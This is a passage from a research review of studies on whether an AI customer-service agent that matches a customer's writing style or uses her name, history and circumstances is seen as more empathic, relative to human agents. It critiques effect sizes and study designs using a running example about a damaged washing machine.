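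They also studied live chats at a large consumer goods company, where the customers gave the ratings. For a typical complaint, closer matching went with a lower rating. If the researchers standardised their measures as they did in the first study, each additional standard deviation of matching changed the rating on a five-point scale by

−0.18 + 0.14z

where z is how many standard deviations more negative than average the complaint was. For an average complaint, z is 0 and the change is −0.18 points. For a complaint two standard deviations more negative than average, the change is +0.10. The expression reaches zero at z ≈ 1.3, so matching went with better ratings only for roughly the angriest tenth of customers, assuming that negativity follows a bell curve. Both coefficients are imprecise, so the true turning point could be quite different.

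According to the paper's summary, employees can improve customers' perceptions by matching their style, but the live chat results support this only for very negative complaints, and those results are correlational. A calm customer who wants a returns label may be happy with a standard reply that solves the problem, even if it doesn't sound like her. Villarroel Ordenes and colleagues asked whether the solution met the customer's needs, not whether the employee seemed to understand or care. They also did not test whether an AI agent could get the same benefit from matching an angry customer.

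### Chatbots that adapt to each user

Experiments with adaptive chatbots test the AI half of the comparison more directly. *Effects of communication style on relational outcomes* (2023) reports two experiments with a virtual service agent. The agent kept a task-oriented style throughout, kept a social style throughout, or copied the style of the customer's previous message. One experiment used a hedonic service (used for pleasure) and the other a utilitarian service (used for a practical purpose).

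Copying the customer's style affected engagement in the hedonic service but had no significant effect on it in the utilitarian one. Rapport, the closer of the two outcomes to empathy, depended in both services on whether the agent used social cues. In the hedonic service, it made no difference to rapport whether those cues were part of a constant style or copied from the customer. These results are discouraging for a help desk, since a complaint about a scratched washing machine is a practical matter.

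Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, found that adapting to the user's language could even do harm. In June 2025, 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model. About half used a version with a fixed instruction to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal. For the others, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages before each reply and turned the result into a new instruction, such as to adopt a casual and friendly tone.

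Participants rated the constant chatbot as more adaptive than the one that actually adapted (4.14 against 3.74 out of 5). They were also more satisfied with it and found it slightly more personalised. The reported effect size for satisfaction is d = 0.35, though the test statistic implies about 0.42. This evidence is weakened by the number of main outcomes tested, which was seven. A strict correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.007, and the satisfaction result (p = 0.009) would just miss it.

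The average matching score also did not differ significantly between the two versions; the adaptive chatbot only avoided the gradual decline in matching that occurred with the constant one. The experiment therefore shows more about frequent changes of instruction than about close matching. Brandt and Wang suggest that these changes made the chatbot's personality seem incoherent, but they did not vary coherence to test this. A stronger model might adapt more smoothly.

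Earlier research is more favourable to matching. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) cites studies in which people found a voice agent more trustworthy when it matched their conversational style, and in which multilingual users preferred a chatbot that mixed languages as they did. Mixing languages is much easier to notice than using the same proportion of prepositions. People may only appreciate matching that they can notice, or that makes the reply easier to read.

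### Styles that are the same for everyone

Most research on chatbots' language tests a single style used with every customer. A chatbot that is always casual matches casual customers only by chance and doesn't match formal ones. These experiments can show which tone a company should choose, but they don't test personalisation.

Concrete language is a partial exception, because being specific often means repeating a detail from the customer's request, which tailors the reply to that customer. In *How Concrete Language Shapes Customer Satisfaction* (2019), Packard and Berger report that customers were more satisfied when employees used more specific words. In one experiment, the employee's replies to a customer who wanted a grey t-shirt ranged from "I'll go look for that" to "I'll go search for that t-shirt in grey". The more concrete versions made the employee seem more involved in the customer's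 needs, which is close to perceived empathy.

The American Marketing Association's *Chatbots That Use More Concrete Language Improve Customer Satisfaction* summarises three experiments by Jiménez-Barreto and colleagues on concrete language in chatbots. A chatbot using concrete language might say goodbye with "Thank you for your booking; see you next Friday." Concrete language made chatbots seem more competent and increased satisfaction. Human employees who used less concrete language did as well as chatbots that used concrete language on competence, satisfaction and perceived shopping efficiency.

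That comparison is encouraging for companies with chatbots, but it does not show that the gap closes. Packard and Berger found that employees also benefit from concrete language. Employees could therefore move ahead again by using it. The summarised outcomes also do not include perceived empathy.

An experiment by Choi, Liu and Mattila varied the agent and the language independently. UNSW BusinessThink's *How should a robot talk to a customer?* describes how 173 American adults imagined asking a hotel concierge about places to eat. The concierge was a person, a robot or a kiosk, and used either literal language ("the restaurant has a nice interior design") or figurative language ("the restaurant looks more stunning than a palace"). When the person or the robot used literal language, participants rated the service marginally better and found the concierge more credible. The language made no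 difference for the kiosk.

If literal language helps a person and a robot about equally, it leaves the gap between them unchanged. But with six groups of about 29 people, the experiment could easily have missed a change. The participants were also asking for a recommendation rather than complaining, and neither the person nor the robot adapted its style to how they wrote.

In the 2024 doctoral thesis *Providing Personalised Experience in Text-based Customer Service Conversations*, Blümel also found similar effects for human and AI agents. Blümel analysed real service conversations between people on social media and ran an experiment with a generative AI chatbot. In both, small talk and repetitive vocabulary made customers' emotional experience worse. The effects of style also depended on the stage of the conversation, the customer's initial emotion and their history with the company. This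 is a reason to adapt to the customer's situation, which may be quite different from copying their style.

### Formality, friendliness and length

Liebrecht, Sander and van Hooijdonk (2020), in *Too Informal*, had 122 people complete service tasks with a formal or an informal chatbot. The informal one used emoticons, abbreviations such as "ASAP" and exclamations such as "woohoo". It gave people a stronger sense of dealing with another social being. That sense was correlated with better ratings of the interaction and the brand, but may not have caused them.

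Liebrecht and colleagues also tested whether brand familiarity mattered. In earlier research on human service messages, people considered informal language appropriate from a familiar brand but inappropriate from an unfamiliar one. Liebrecht and colleagues did not find this pattern for chatbots. People may be less strict about how a machine should address a stranger, so adjusting a chatbot's formality might help less than adjusting an employee's. This is only a possibility, because the two results come from separate studies.

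*Chatbots language design* (2021) compared replies that gave the same information in different registers (styles of language suited to particular situations). Participants believed that all the replies came from a chatbot for tourists. The register affected how appropriate and credible the replies seemed, and how good the overall experience was. Customers may therefore expect a help desk to use the register typical of help desks, even when they write to it informally.

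In the newest test of a fixed tone, Derner and colleagues had 312 Americans use either a friendly or a direct chatbot, built on GPT-4.1, to find an embassy on a map. They gave another 158 people written directions instead.

| Outcome | Friendly chatbot | Direct chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the communication (19 to 133) | 101.9 | 95.9 |
| Found the embassy | 76% | 62% |

The difference in satisfaction is equivalent to d = 0.36. But the friendly chatbot also repeated directions when people seemed confused, so its advantage did not come from tone alone. Friendliness had no significant effect on how natural the conversation seemed or on whether participants would have preferred to ask a human. The group with written directions found the embassy most often, which suggests that clear instructions can matter more than conversational style.

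Customers may differ in the style they want. *Elaborate or Succinct* (2026) reports three experiments in which detailed chatbot replies satisfied customers more than brief ones did, because the detailed replies seemed warmer. Customers who regarded service as a simple exchange responded better to brief replies. Similarly, students with this attitude preferred an unemotional chatbot to a cheerful one.

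This supports adapting the length of a reply to the customer's preferences, but her own writing is an unreliable guide to them. Ms Brandt may type three short lines because she is on a train and still want a full explanation of how the repair will work, so a chatbot that matched her brevity would be less helpful.

### The comparison that is missing

Six of these studies come closest to testing whether matching narrows the gap, but none has all the necessary parts.

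| Study | Agents | Did replies match the individual's style? | Perceived empathy measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astvansh | Human and AI | Compared content, not style | No |
| Villarroel Ordenes and colleagues | Human | Yes, to varying degrees | No |
| *Effects of communication style on relational outcomes* | AI | Yes, in some conditions | No, but rapport |
| Brandt and Wang | AI | Yes, in some conditions | No, but rapport |
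| Jiménez-Barreto and colleagues | Human and AI | No | No |
| Choi, Liu and Mattila | Human and AI | No | No |

Combining the human results from one study with the AI results from another would not give a usable estimate of how much matching narrows the gap, because the tasks and outcomes are too different. Companies have little reason to expect that copying each customer's style will make an AI agent seem as empathic as a person. The evidence doesn't rule this out, especially for very angry customers, whose style employees may do better to match. A clear and consistent tone seems safer for now.

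A better experiment would ask participants to write their own complaints and then show each one a reply labelled as human or AI. Half of the replies under each label would match the participant's own style, and half would match the style of another participant chosen at random. Both halves would then be equally varied and differ only in whether the style matched the reader's. Participants would rate empathy on a scale that excludes individual attention. To measure a text effect as well, researchers would also need real employees to write some of the replies.

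Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose matching raised the AI's empathy rating by d = 0.36, as much as friendliness raised satisfaction in the map experiment, and did not change the human agent's rating. That would close about two fifths of a gap of 0.85, and researchers would need nearly 1,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

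## Whether using the customer's name, history and circumstances narrows the gap

Customers may perceive less empathy from an AI agent because they expect it to treat everyone alike. If so, using personal details should increase perceived empathy more for an AI agent than for an employee, because customers already expect employees to see them as individuals. Few experiments have tested this, and most of those concern medical advice rather than complaints to a company.

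### The belief that machines treat everyone alike

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "uniqueness neglect" for the concern that an AI is less able than a person to account for someone's unique characteristics and circumstances. In their experiments, people were less willing to use health care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. Participants resisted an automated examination even when told it was equally accurate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *I Psychologist*.

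Several of the results point to uniqueness neglect as a cause. People who considered themselves more unique resisted the AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a human's decision, and when the care was for somebody else. If people worry only about their own uniqueness being overlooked, help-desk studies that ask onlookers to rate replies to other customers may understate the benefit of tailoring.

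The result for personalised care is encouraging, but it concerns how the researchers described the care, not what an agent wrote to a patient. The study also measured willingness to accept care, not perceived empathy. If a retailer labelled its chat "personalised support" but kept sending everyone the same replies, customers would probably soon stop believing the label.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) asked whether the resistance was strong enough by itself to determine which provider people choose. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that it is one consideration among several, and that their claim applies when all else is equal. So Ms Brandt might accept an impersonal chatbot that can book a repair at midnight, even if she would prefer an employee when one is available.

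Carrilho and colleagues make a similar argument about service recovery, but their experiments with Mario did not test whether addressing the customer's own case would help.

### The same reply with and without personal details

Suppose the retailer sends Ms Brandt this generic reply: "Dear customer, we are sorry that your appliance arrived damaged. We will replace the damaged part free of charge. Please tell us which day suits you."

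A personalised reply could offer the same remedy: "Dear Ms Brandt, I'm sorry that the washing machine we delivered on Tuesday has a scratched door, especially after we missed the delivery in May. You told us then that you had taken the morning off work. The scratch doesn't affect the machine, so your tenants can use it from Friday. We will replace the door free of charge. Please tell us which day suits you."

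The second reply contains four kinds of personal detail, each with its own risk.

| Detail | Where the agent finds it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her name | Customer database | The greeting is too familiar, or the name is wrong |
| The missed delivery | Order history | It reminds her of an earlier failure |
| The morning off work | An earlier conversation | She didn't expect the company to keep it |
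| The tenants | Her current message | The agent draws the wrong conclusion from it |

An experiment that compared only these two replies could not show which detail mattered. The personalised reply is also more than twice as long, and readers may take length as a sign of effort. A better generic reply would be equally long, perhaps with added sentences about how door replacements work. To measure how much personalisation narrows the gap, researchers would also have to show both replies under Daniel's name and under the AI system's.

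The remedy is harder to keep constant. If the agent used what it knew about the tenants to arrange a more convenient visit, Ms Brandt would get better service as well as a more personal message. This is an advantage of personalisation for a company, but it makes the effect on perceived empathy harder to isolate.

### First names in apology emails

A name is the easiest detail to add, and companies already use it routinely. *Digital presence in service recovery* (Walsh, Shiu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Dickinger and Bauernfeind (2009) in which airlines included the customer's name in about 90% of their email replies to complaints and 66% of their replies to ordinary inquiries.

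There is little evidence that using the customer's name has much effect. Neale and Murphy (2007) studied the emails that 184 Australian students received after complaining to companies. Students addressed by name were no more satisfied than those who were not, but students whose email closed with the sender's name were more satisfied than those whose email did not. About 90% of the emails included both names, so each comparison depends on the few emails without the name in question. Strauss and Hill (2001) also linked the sender's name to satisfaction, though with only 31 students. Packard and colleagues (2018) found that customers perceived more empathy when the agent wrote "I" instead of "we".

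These results suggest that evidence that a particular person is replying may matter more than the use of the customer's name. An AI agent can use the name as easily as a human agent can, but it can't truthfully say that a person is replying.

Walsh and colleagues tested whether using the customer's name works well together with showing the employee. In their first experiment, 418 people imagined that a car rental firm had lost their $120 booking and made them wait 45 minutes. Three days later, the firm sent an apology email from an employee called Tom Miller. The email began with either "Dear customer" or the participant's first name, and Tom's signature came with or without his photograph.

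The photograph raised participants' sense of rapport with the sender by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale when the greeting was "Dear customer", but this effect was not significant (p = 0.098). It lowered rapport by 0.40 points when the greeting used a first name (p = 0.006). The two effects differed significantly, by 0.64 points (p = 0.002). Participants who felt more rapport were also more satisfied and more willing to rent from the firm again.

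Walsh and colleagues suggest that a customer whom a company has let down expects to have the higher status in the exchange. A first name together with a photograph may give the employee too much prominence. They did not measure perceived status, however. A simpler possibility is that the greeting seemed automatic, because only participants in the first-name groups had to type their name into the survey before they read the email. Participants also paid limited attention to the greeting. Those who had read "Dear customer" gave an average of 3.83 out of 7 to the statement that the firm had addressed them by name.

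The second experiment added compensation of $0, $20, $60 or $120. With no compensation, the interaction between a first name and a photograph was again negative for satisfaction (−1.49, p = 0.016). With $20, it was large and positive (+2.64, p < 0.001), and with $60 or $120 it was not significant. Walsh and colleagues conclude that even a small payment removes the harm.

A complete reversal at $20 that vanishes at $60 is hard to explain, though. The 449 participants were spread over 16 groups of 20 to 32 people, so chance could easily produce strange patterns. The paper's results for willingness to return are also inconsistent. It reports that with $20 the photograph lowered willingness by 1.18 points after a first name and raised it by 0.94 after "Dear customer", but its interaction of +2.12 requires the reverse. The effect of the money is much clearer. Customers who received $60 or more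 were more satisfied than those who received $20 or nothing, whatever the greeting and signature.

Both experiments had a human sender and measured rapport or satisfaction instead of perceived empathy, so they can't show whether using a first name makes a chatbot seem more empathetic. They show that two personal touches can be worse than one. Employees may also object to personal touches. In a preliminary survey of 203 frontline workers, only five said they would definitely choose an employer that required their photograph in such emails.

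### A doctor who remembers the last visit

Remembering an earlier conversation is stronger evidence of individual attention than inserting a name. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do You Feel Special When an AI Doctor Remembers You?* In September 2020, 212 people had two online chats, about ten days apart, about their risk of Covid-19. The researchers introduced the doctor, Alex, as a human, an AI or a human assisted by AI, but a scripted chatbot wrote every message. In the second chat, Alex remembered three details for about half of the participants.

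| Detail | Alex remembered | Alex did not remember |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Welcome, Lisa" | Asked what name the patient preferred |
| Heart disease | "I recall that you don't have heart disease, is that correct?" | "Do you have heart disease?" |
| Hand washing | Repeated the patient's earlier answer and asked for an update | Asked how often the patient washed their hands |

Participants noticed the difference. On average, they rated how far the doctor treated them as an individual at 5.59 with the remembered details and 3.83 without them (d ≈ 1.5).

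People were more willing to follow the advice of a human or AI-assisted doctor who remembered them, and found that doctor less intrusive. Both effects were reversed for an AI doctor. This pattern would mean that remembered details widen the gap.

The evidence that memory had different effects for the different doctors is weak. The test for this gave p = 0.09 for both outcomes, though Chen and colleagues count it as support. A more serious problem is that 54 of the 69 people with the "human" doctor thought they had talked to an AI. Alex answered every message after two seconds, which may have revealed that the replies were scripted. The intended comparison between a human and an AI was therefore mostly between people who all believed they were talking to an AI.

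Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis using what participants believed about the doctor. The result for following advice was now significant (p = 0.036), but the result for intrusiveness was not (p = 0.29). This analysis loses the benefit of random assignment, because people who recognise a script may also react differently to medical advice. At most 15 people in the human group could have believed the label, which is seven or eight for each version of the chat.

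The experiment was also small. With about 35 people in each combination, a change in the human-AI gap had to be about 0.95 standard deviations, roughly the size of the whole empathy gap in the calls with Mario, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

UC Santa Barbara's *Paging Doctor Robot?* describes the backlash against the AI doctor without mentioning these doubts. It adds that patients expected a human doctor to remember them and were less likely to comply with one who forgot. Customers probably expect this less of a large help desk, where a different employee may answer each time.

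### Social details and control over the data

*When an AI Doctor Gets Personal* reports a larger experiment by members of the same team, with a more favourable result. According to Penn State's *Personal info and privacy control may be key to better visits*, 382 people had two scripted chats about diet, exercise and mental health, about two weeks apart. The researchers again varied whether the doctor was presented as a human, an AI or an AI-assisted human. At the second visit, the doctor either recalled medical details or social ones, such as the patient's job and hobbies, or asked for them again. Half the participants could choose at the end whether to save their information on the platform.

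Patients were more satisfied with an AI doctor that recalled social details, but only if they were given the choice. They seemed to think the AI had made more effort to treat them as individuals. This surprised Cheng Chen, the study's lead author, because an AI system treats all data the same, so recalling social details takes it no extra effort.

Patients could decide whether to save anything only after the doctor had used the details, so the choice can't have protected them from the recall. It may have helped by making them feel that they had some say. A retailer could offer a similar choice by asking Ms Brandt whether it should remember that the flat has tenants.

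According to the abstract of *When an AI Doctor Gets Personal* (2024), people assigned to a human or AI-assisted doctor did not seem to need social details or privacy control to feel close to the doctor. This is the best sign so far that personal details might help an AI more than a human. However, it doesn't measure whether the gap closed, because the benefit for the AI was in satisfaction and the result for the other doctors was in closeness. The groups were again small. Even if the researchers had only varied recall as present or absent, each combination would have had about 32 people, and separating medical from social details makes the groups smaller.

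Differences in personalisation may explain why the two doctor experiments got conflicting results. The AI doctor that provoked a negative reaction used mostly medical details and offered no control, while the one that pleased patients used social details and did offer control. This fits the idea that people welcome signs of attention but dislike feeling that a machine holds a file on them. The experiments also differed in topic, outcomes and year, so this explanation remains a guess.

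Joseph Walther suggests that people feel known when a comment draws on their own history rather than comparing them with others. Telling a student that her homework is better than her earlier work shows that the teacher knows her, whereas telling her that it is better than other students' only compares numbers. Similarly, "This is your second problem with a delivery from us" is more personal than "Many customers have had problems this week".

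### Replies built on the particulars of the complaint

An agent doesn't need a database to respond to what the customer has just written, and in the Cambridge framework of relational personalisation, a good reply starts there. Blümel and Zaki divide the framework into four steps in *Providing a personalised service experience using artificial intelligence*. For Ms Brandt, the steps might work as follows.

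1. Contextualisation: the agent works out that she is annoyed about the scratch but more worried about Friday.
2. Conversation style: it answers the practical question and adds only as much sympathy as suits her mood.
3. Delegation: if it can't book a repair, it passes her to an employee together with what it has learned about the tenants.
4. Training: the company uses good data from such conversations to improve later replies.

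An earlier version by Blümel and Jha has six stages, including one in which the agent carries out the customer's request. That stage is easy to overlook in research on wording. When Blümel and Jha tried to buy something through chats at the retailers Sephora and Marks & Spencer, the agents sent them to a website or a call centre. A chatbot that recognises why Friday matters to a customer but can't book a fitter has personalised its sympathy without carrying out the request.

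The framework is a plan for designing agents, not evidence that they seem more empathic. Blümel later tested parts of it in the thesis discussed above and found that cognitive empathy considerably improved customers' emotional experience with both human and AI agents, while affective empathy made it worse with both. A reply that says what the scratch means for the tenants shows cognitive empathy, so these results support using the customer's circumstances. But if the benefit is similar for humans and AI, it raises both ratings without narrowing the gap.

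Comments that Suh and colleagues collected show that chatbot users like personalised replies. Some of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed thought a chatbot understood them when it remembered details, asked insightful follow-up questions, or did more than repeat their words. One felt "seen and understood" when a chatbot identified reasons for their feelings that they had not mentioned. None of this evidence shows whether a human agent would have gained as much from using the same details.

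### Experiments that vary both agent and personalisation

The medical experiment in *Consumers' responses to personalized service from medical artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2024) comes closest to answering the question about empathy. It compared a human doctor with a medical AI, each offering high or low personalisation. High personalisation improved people's sense of wellbeing with either provider. But people preferred a human doctor for their next visit at both levels of personalisation, and a mediation analysis linked this preference to empathy.

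This suggests that personalisation raises the ratings of both agents without closing the gap. But the paper's abstract reports neither average empathy ratings nor a test of whether the empathy gap changed. The same preference appeared at both levels of personalisation, but it may have been stronger at one than the other.

A second study in the paper used brain scans. The anterior cingulate cortex was more active in highly personalised consultations with either provider. Part of the fusiform cortex was more active with the human doctor at either level of personalisation. The scans are consistent with personalisation and the type of provider having separate effects, but activity in these regions does not show that someone perceived empathy.

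*AI Bias in Online Service Recovery*, a master's thesis from 2025, is closer to Ms Brandt's situation and did measure empathy. Its 125 participants read about a good or poor service recovery by a human or an AI chatbot. They perceived the AI as less empathetic, less fair in how it treated them and less protective of their privacy. However, the thesis did not vary how personal the recovery was.

The table summarises what these experiments add.

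| Experiment | Personal details | Main outcomes | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 212 people | Name, health and habits | Following advice, intrusiveness | May have widened |
| *When an AI Doctor Gets Personal*, 382 people | Social or medical details | Satisfaction, closeness | May have narrowed if patients had privacy control |
| *Consumers' responses to personalized service from medical artificial intelligence and human doctors* | High or low personalisation | Wellbeing, choice of doctor | The preference for a human remained |
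| *AI Bias in Online Service Recovery*, 125 people | None varied | Empathy, fairness, privacy | Not tested for personalisation |

None of these results gives a usable figure for how much personalisation narrows the gap in perceived empathy. Personalisation may have helped to narrow the gap substantially in Liu-Thompkins and colleagues' experiment with the uncomfortable shoes, but the script also changed the sympathy and the service, so we can't tell how much personalisation contributed.

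The two experiments with remembered details were also too small to detect a halving of the gap, because each split its participants among at least six combinations of conditions.

The survey in *Assessing the Impact of Chatbots on Customer Service Efficiency* (Bilal, Mezei and Alam, 2025) covers banking, retail and health care, but it does not settle whether using a customer's personal details narrows the gap. Bilal, Mezei and Alam set out to compare chatbots with human agents and to test interactions "with and without" personalisation features. But they surveyed a convenience sample of 160 people about their past experiences and did not randomly assign anyone to an agent or a type of reply. By personalisation they mainly mean humour and other human-like behaviour, which a chatbot could use identically with every customer.

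Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 1.88 for chatbots and 2.32 for human agents. The reported p-value of 0.084 comes from a regression whose published figures imply 160 data points, but 160 people rating both agents would produce 320, so it can't come from a straightforward comparison of all the ratings. Even a clear difference would not have shown whether personal details narrow the gap, because customers may also have taken easier problems to one agent than to the other.

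### Privacy costs

The lower privacy ratings in the master's thesis suggest that an AI agent is at a disadvantage even before it mentions a personal detail. Mentioning one may make customers think harder about what the company stores. Walsh and colleagues cite White and colleagues (2008), who found that personalised emails provoked resistance, especially when customers saw no use in them. The University of South Florida describes a similar response, reactance, in customers who feel that a chatbot has crossed a boundary. Mentioning the tenants helps Ms Brandt if it settles what happens on Friday, but she gains nothing if the agent does it just to sound attentive.

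Recalling personal details can make a chatbot seem more empathetic, but it can also be unwelcome. Almost all of the 21 people Cao and colleagues interviewed said they shared more when they perceived empathy from a chatbot. One, who had talked to a chatbot about a father's death, felt understood when it recalled earlier conversations about grief. Another liked empathy when discussing bereavement, but not when it carried over into a request for a quick answer. A few said chatbots had brought up sensitive topics in the wrong context.

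Cao and colleagues recruited people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, and all of them had used chatbots for therapy or companionship. Most retail complaints are less sensitive than those conversations. But a customer who tells a help desk about an illness to explain a late payment would probably not want an agent to mention it when she later asks about a delivery.

Most interviewees did nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations, but they asked for control over how a chatbot reuses information in other contexts, clearer rules on who can see it, and automatic deletion. One wanted an independent organisation to confirm that companies delete what they promise to delete. A company therefore can't take a customer's silence as approval. The interviewees' requests fit the experiment in which recalling social details helped only when patients had some control, although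 the interviews can't show that control raises perceived empathy.

### Mistaken details

Personalised replies can also get details wrong, and none of the experiments described here varied whether a remembered detail was correct. An agent that congratulates Ms Brandt on moving into the flat shows that it has her file but has not understood it, a mistake the generic reply would have avoided. Language models can also state false details fluently, so an otherwise attentive message may contain an error.

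Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how often it happens. Suppose that a correct detail raises a customer's empathy rating by 0.3 points and a wrong one lowers it by 1.2. These numbers are invented, but they show the calculation. If p is the share of details that are wrong, the average change is

0.3(1 − p) − 1.2p = 0.3 − 1.5p

The net effect is positive only if p, the share of personal details that are wrong, is below 0.2. If errors cause missed appointments as well as some loss of goodwill, the acceptable share is much lower.

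An agent can reduce the damage by checking a detail before relying on it, as Dr. Alex did with the question about heart disease. The retailer might write to Ms Brandt: "You mentioned that your tenants arrive on Friday. Is that still right?" If it isn't, she can correct it in one word, and the fitter won't turn up at an empty flat.
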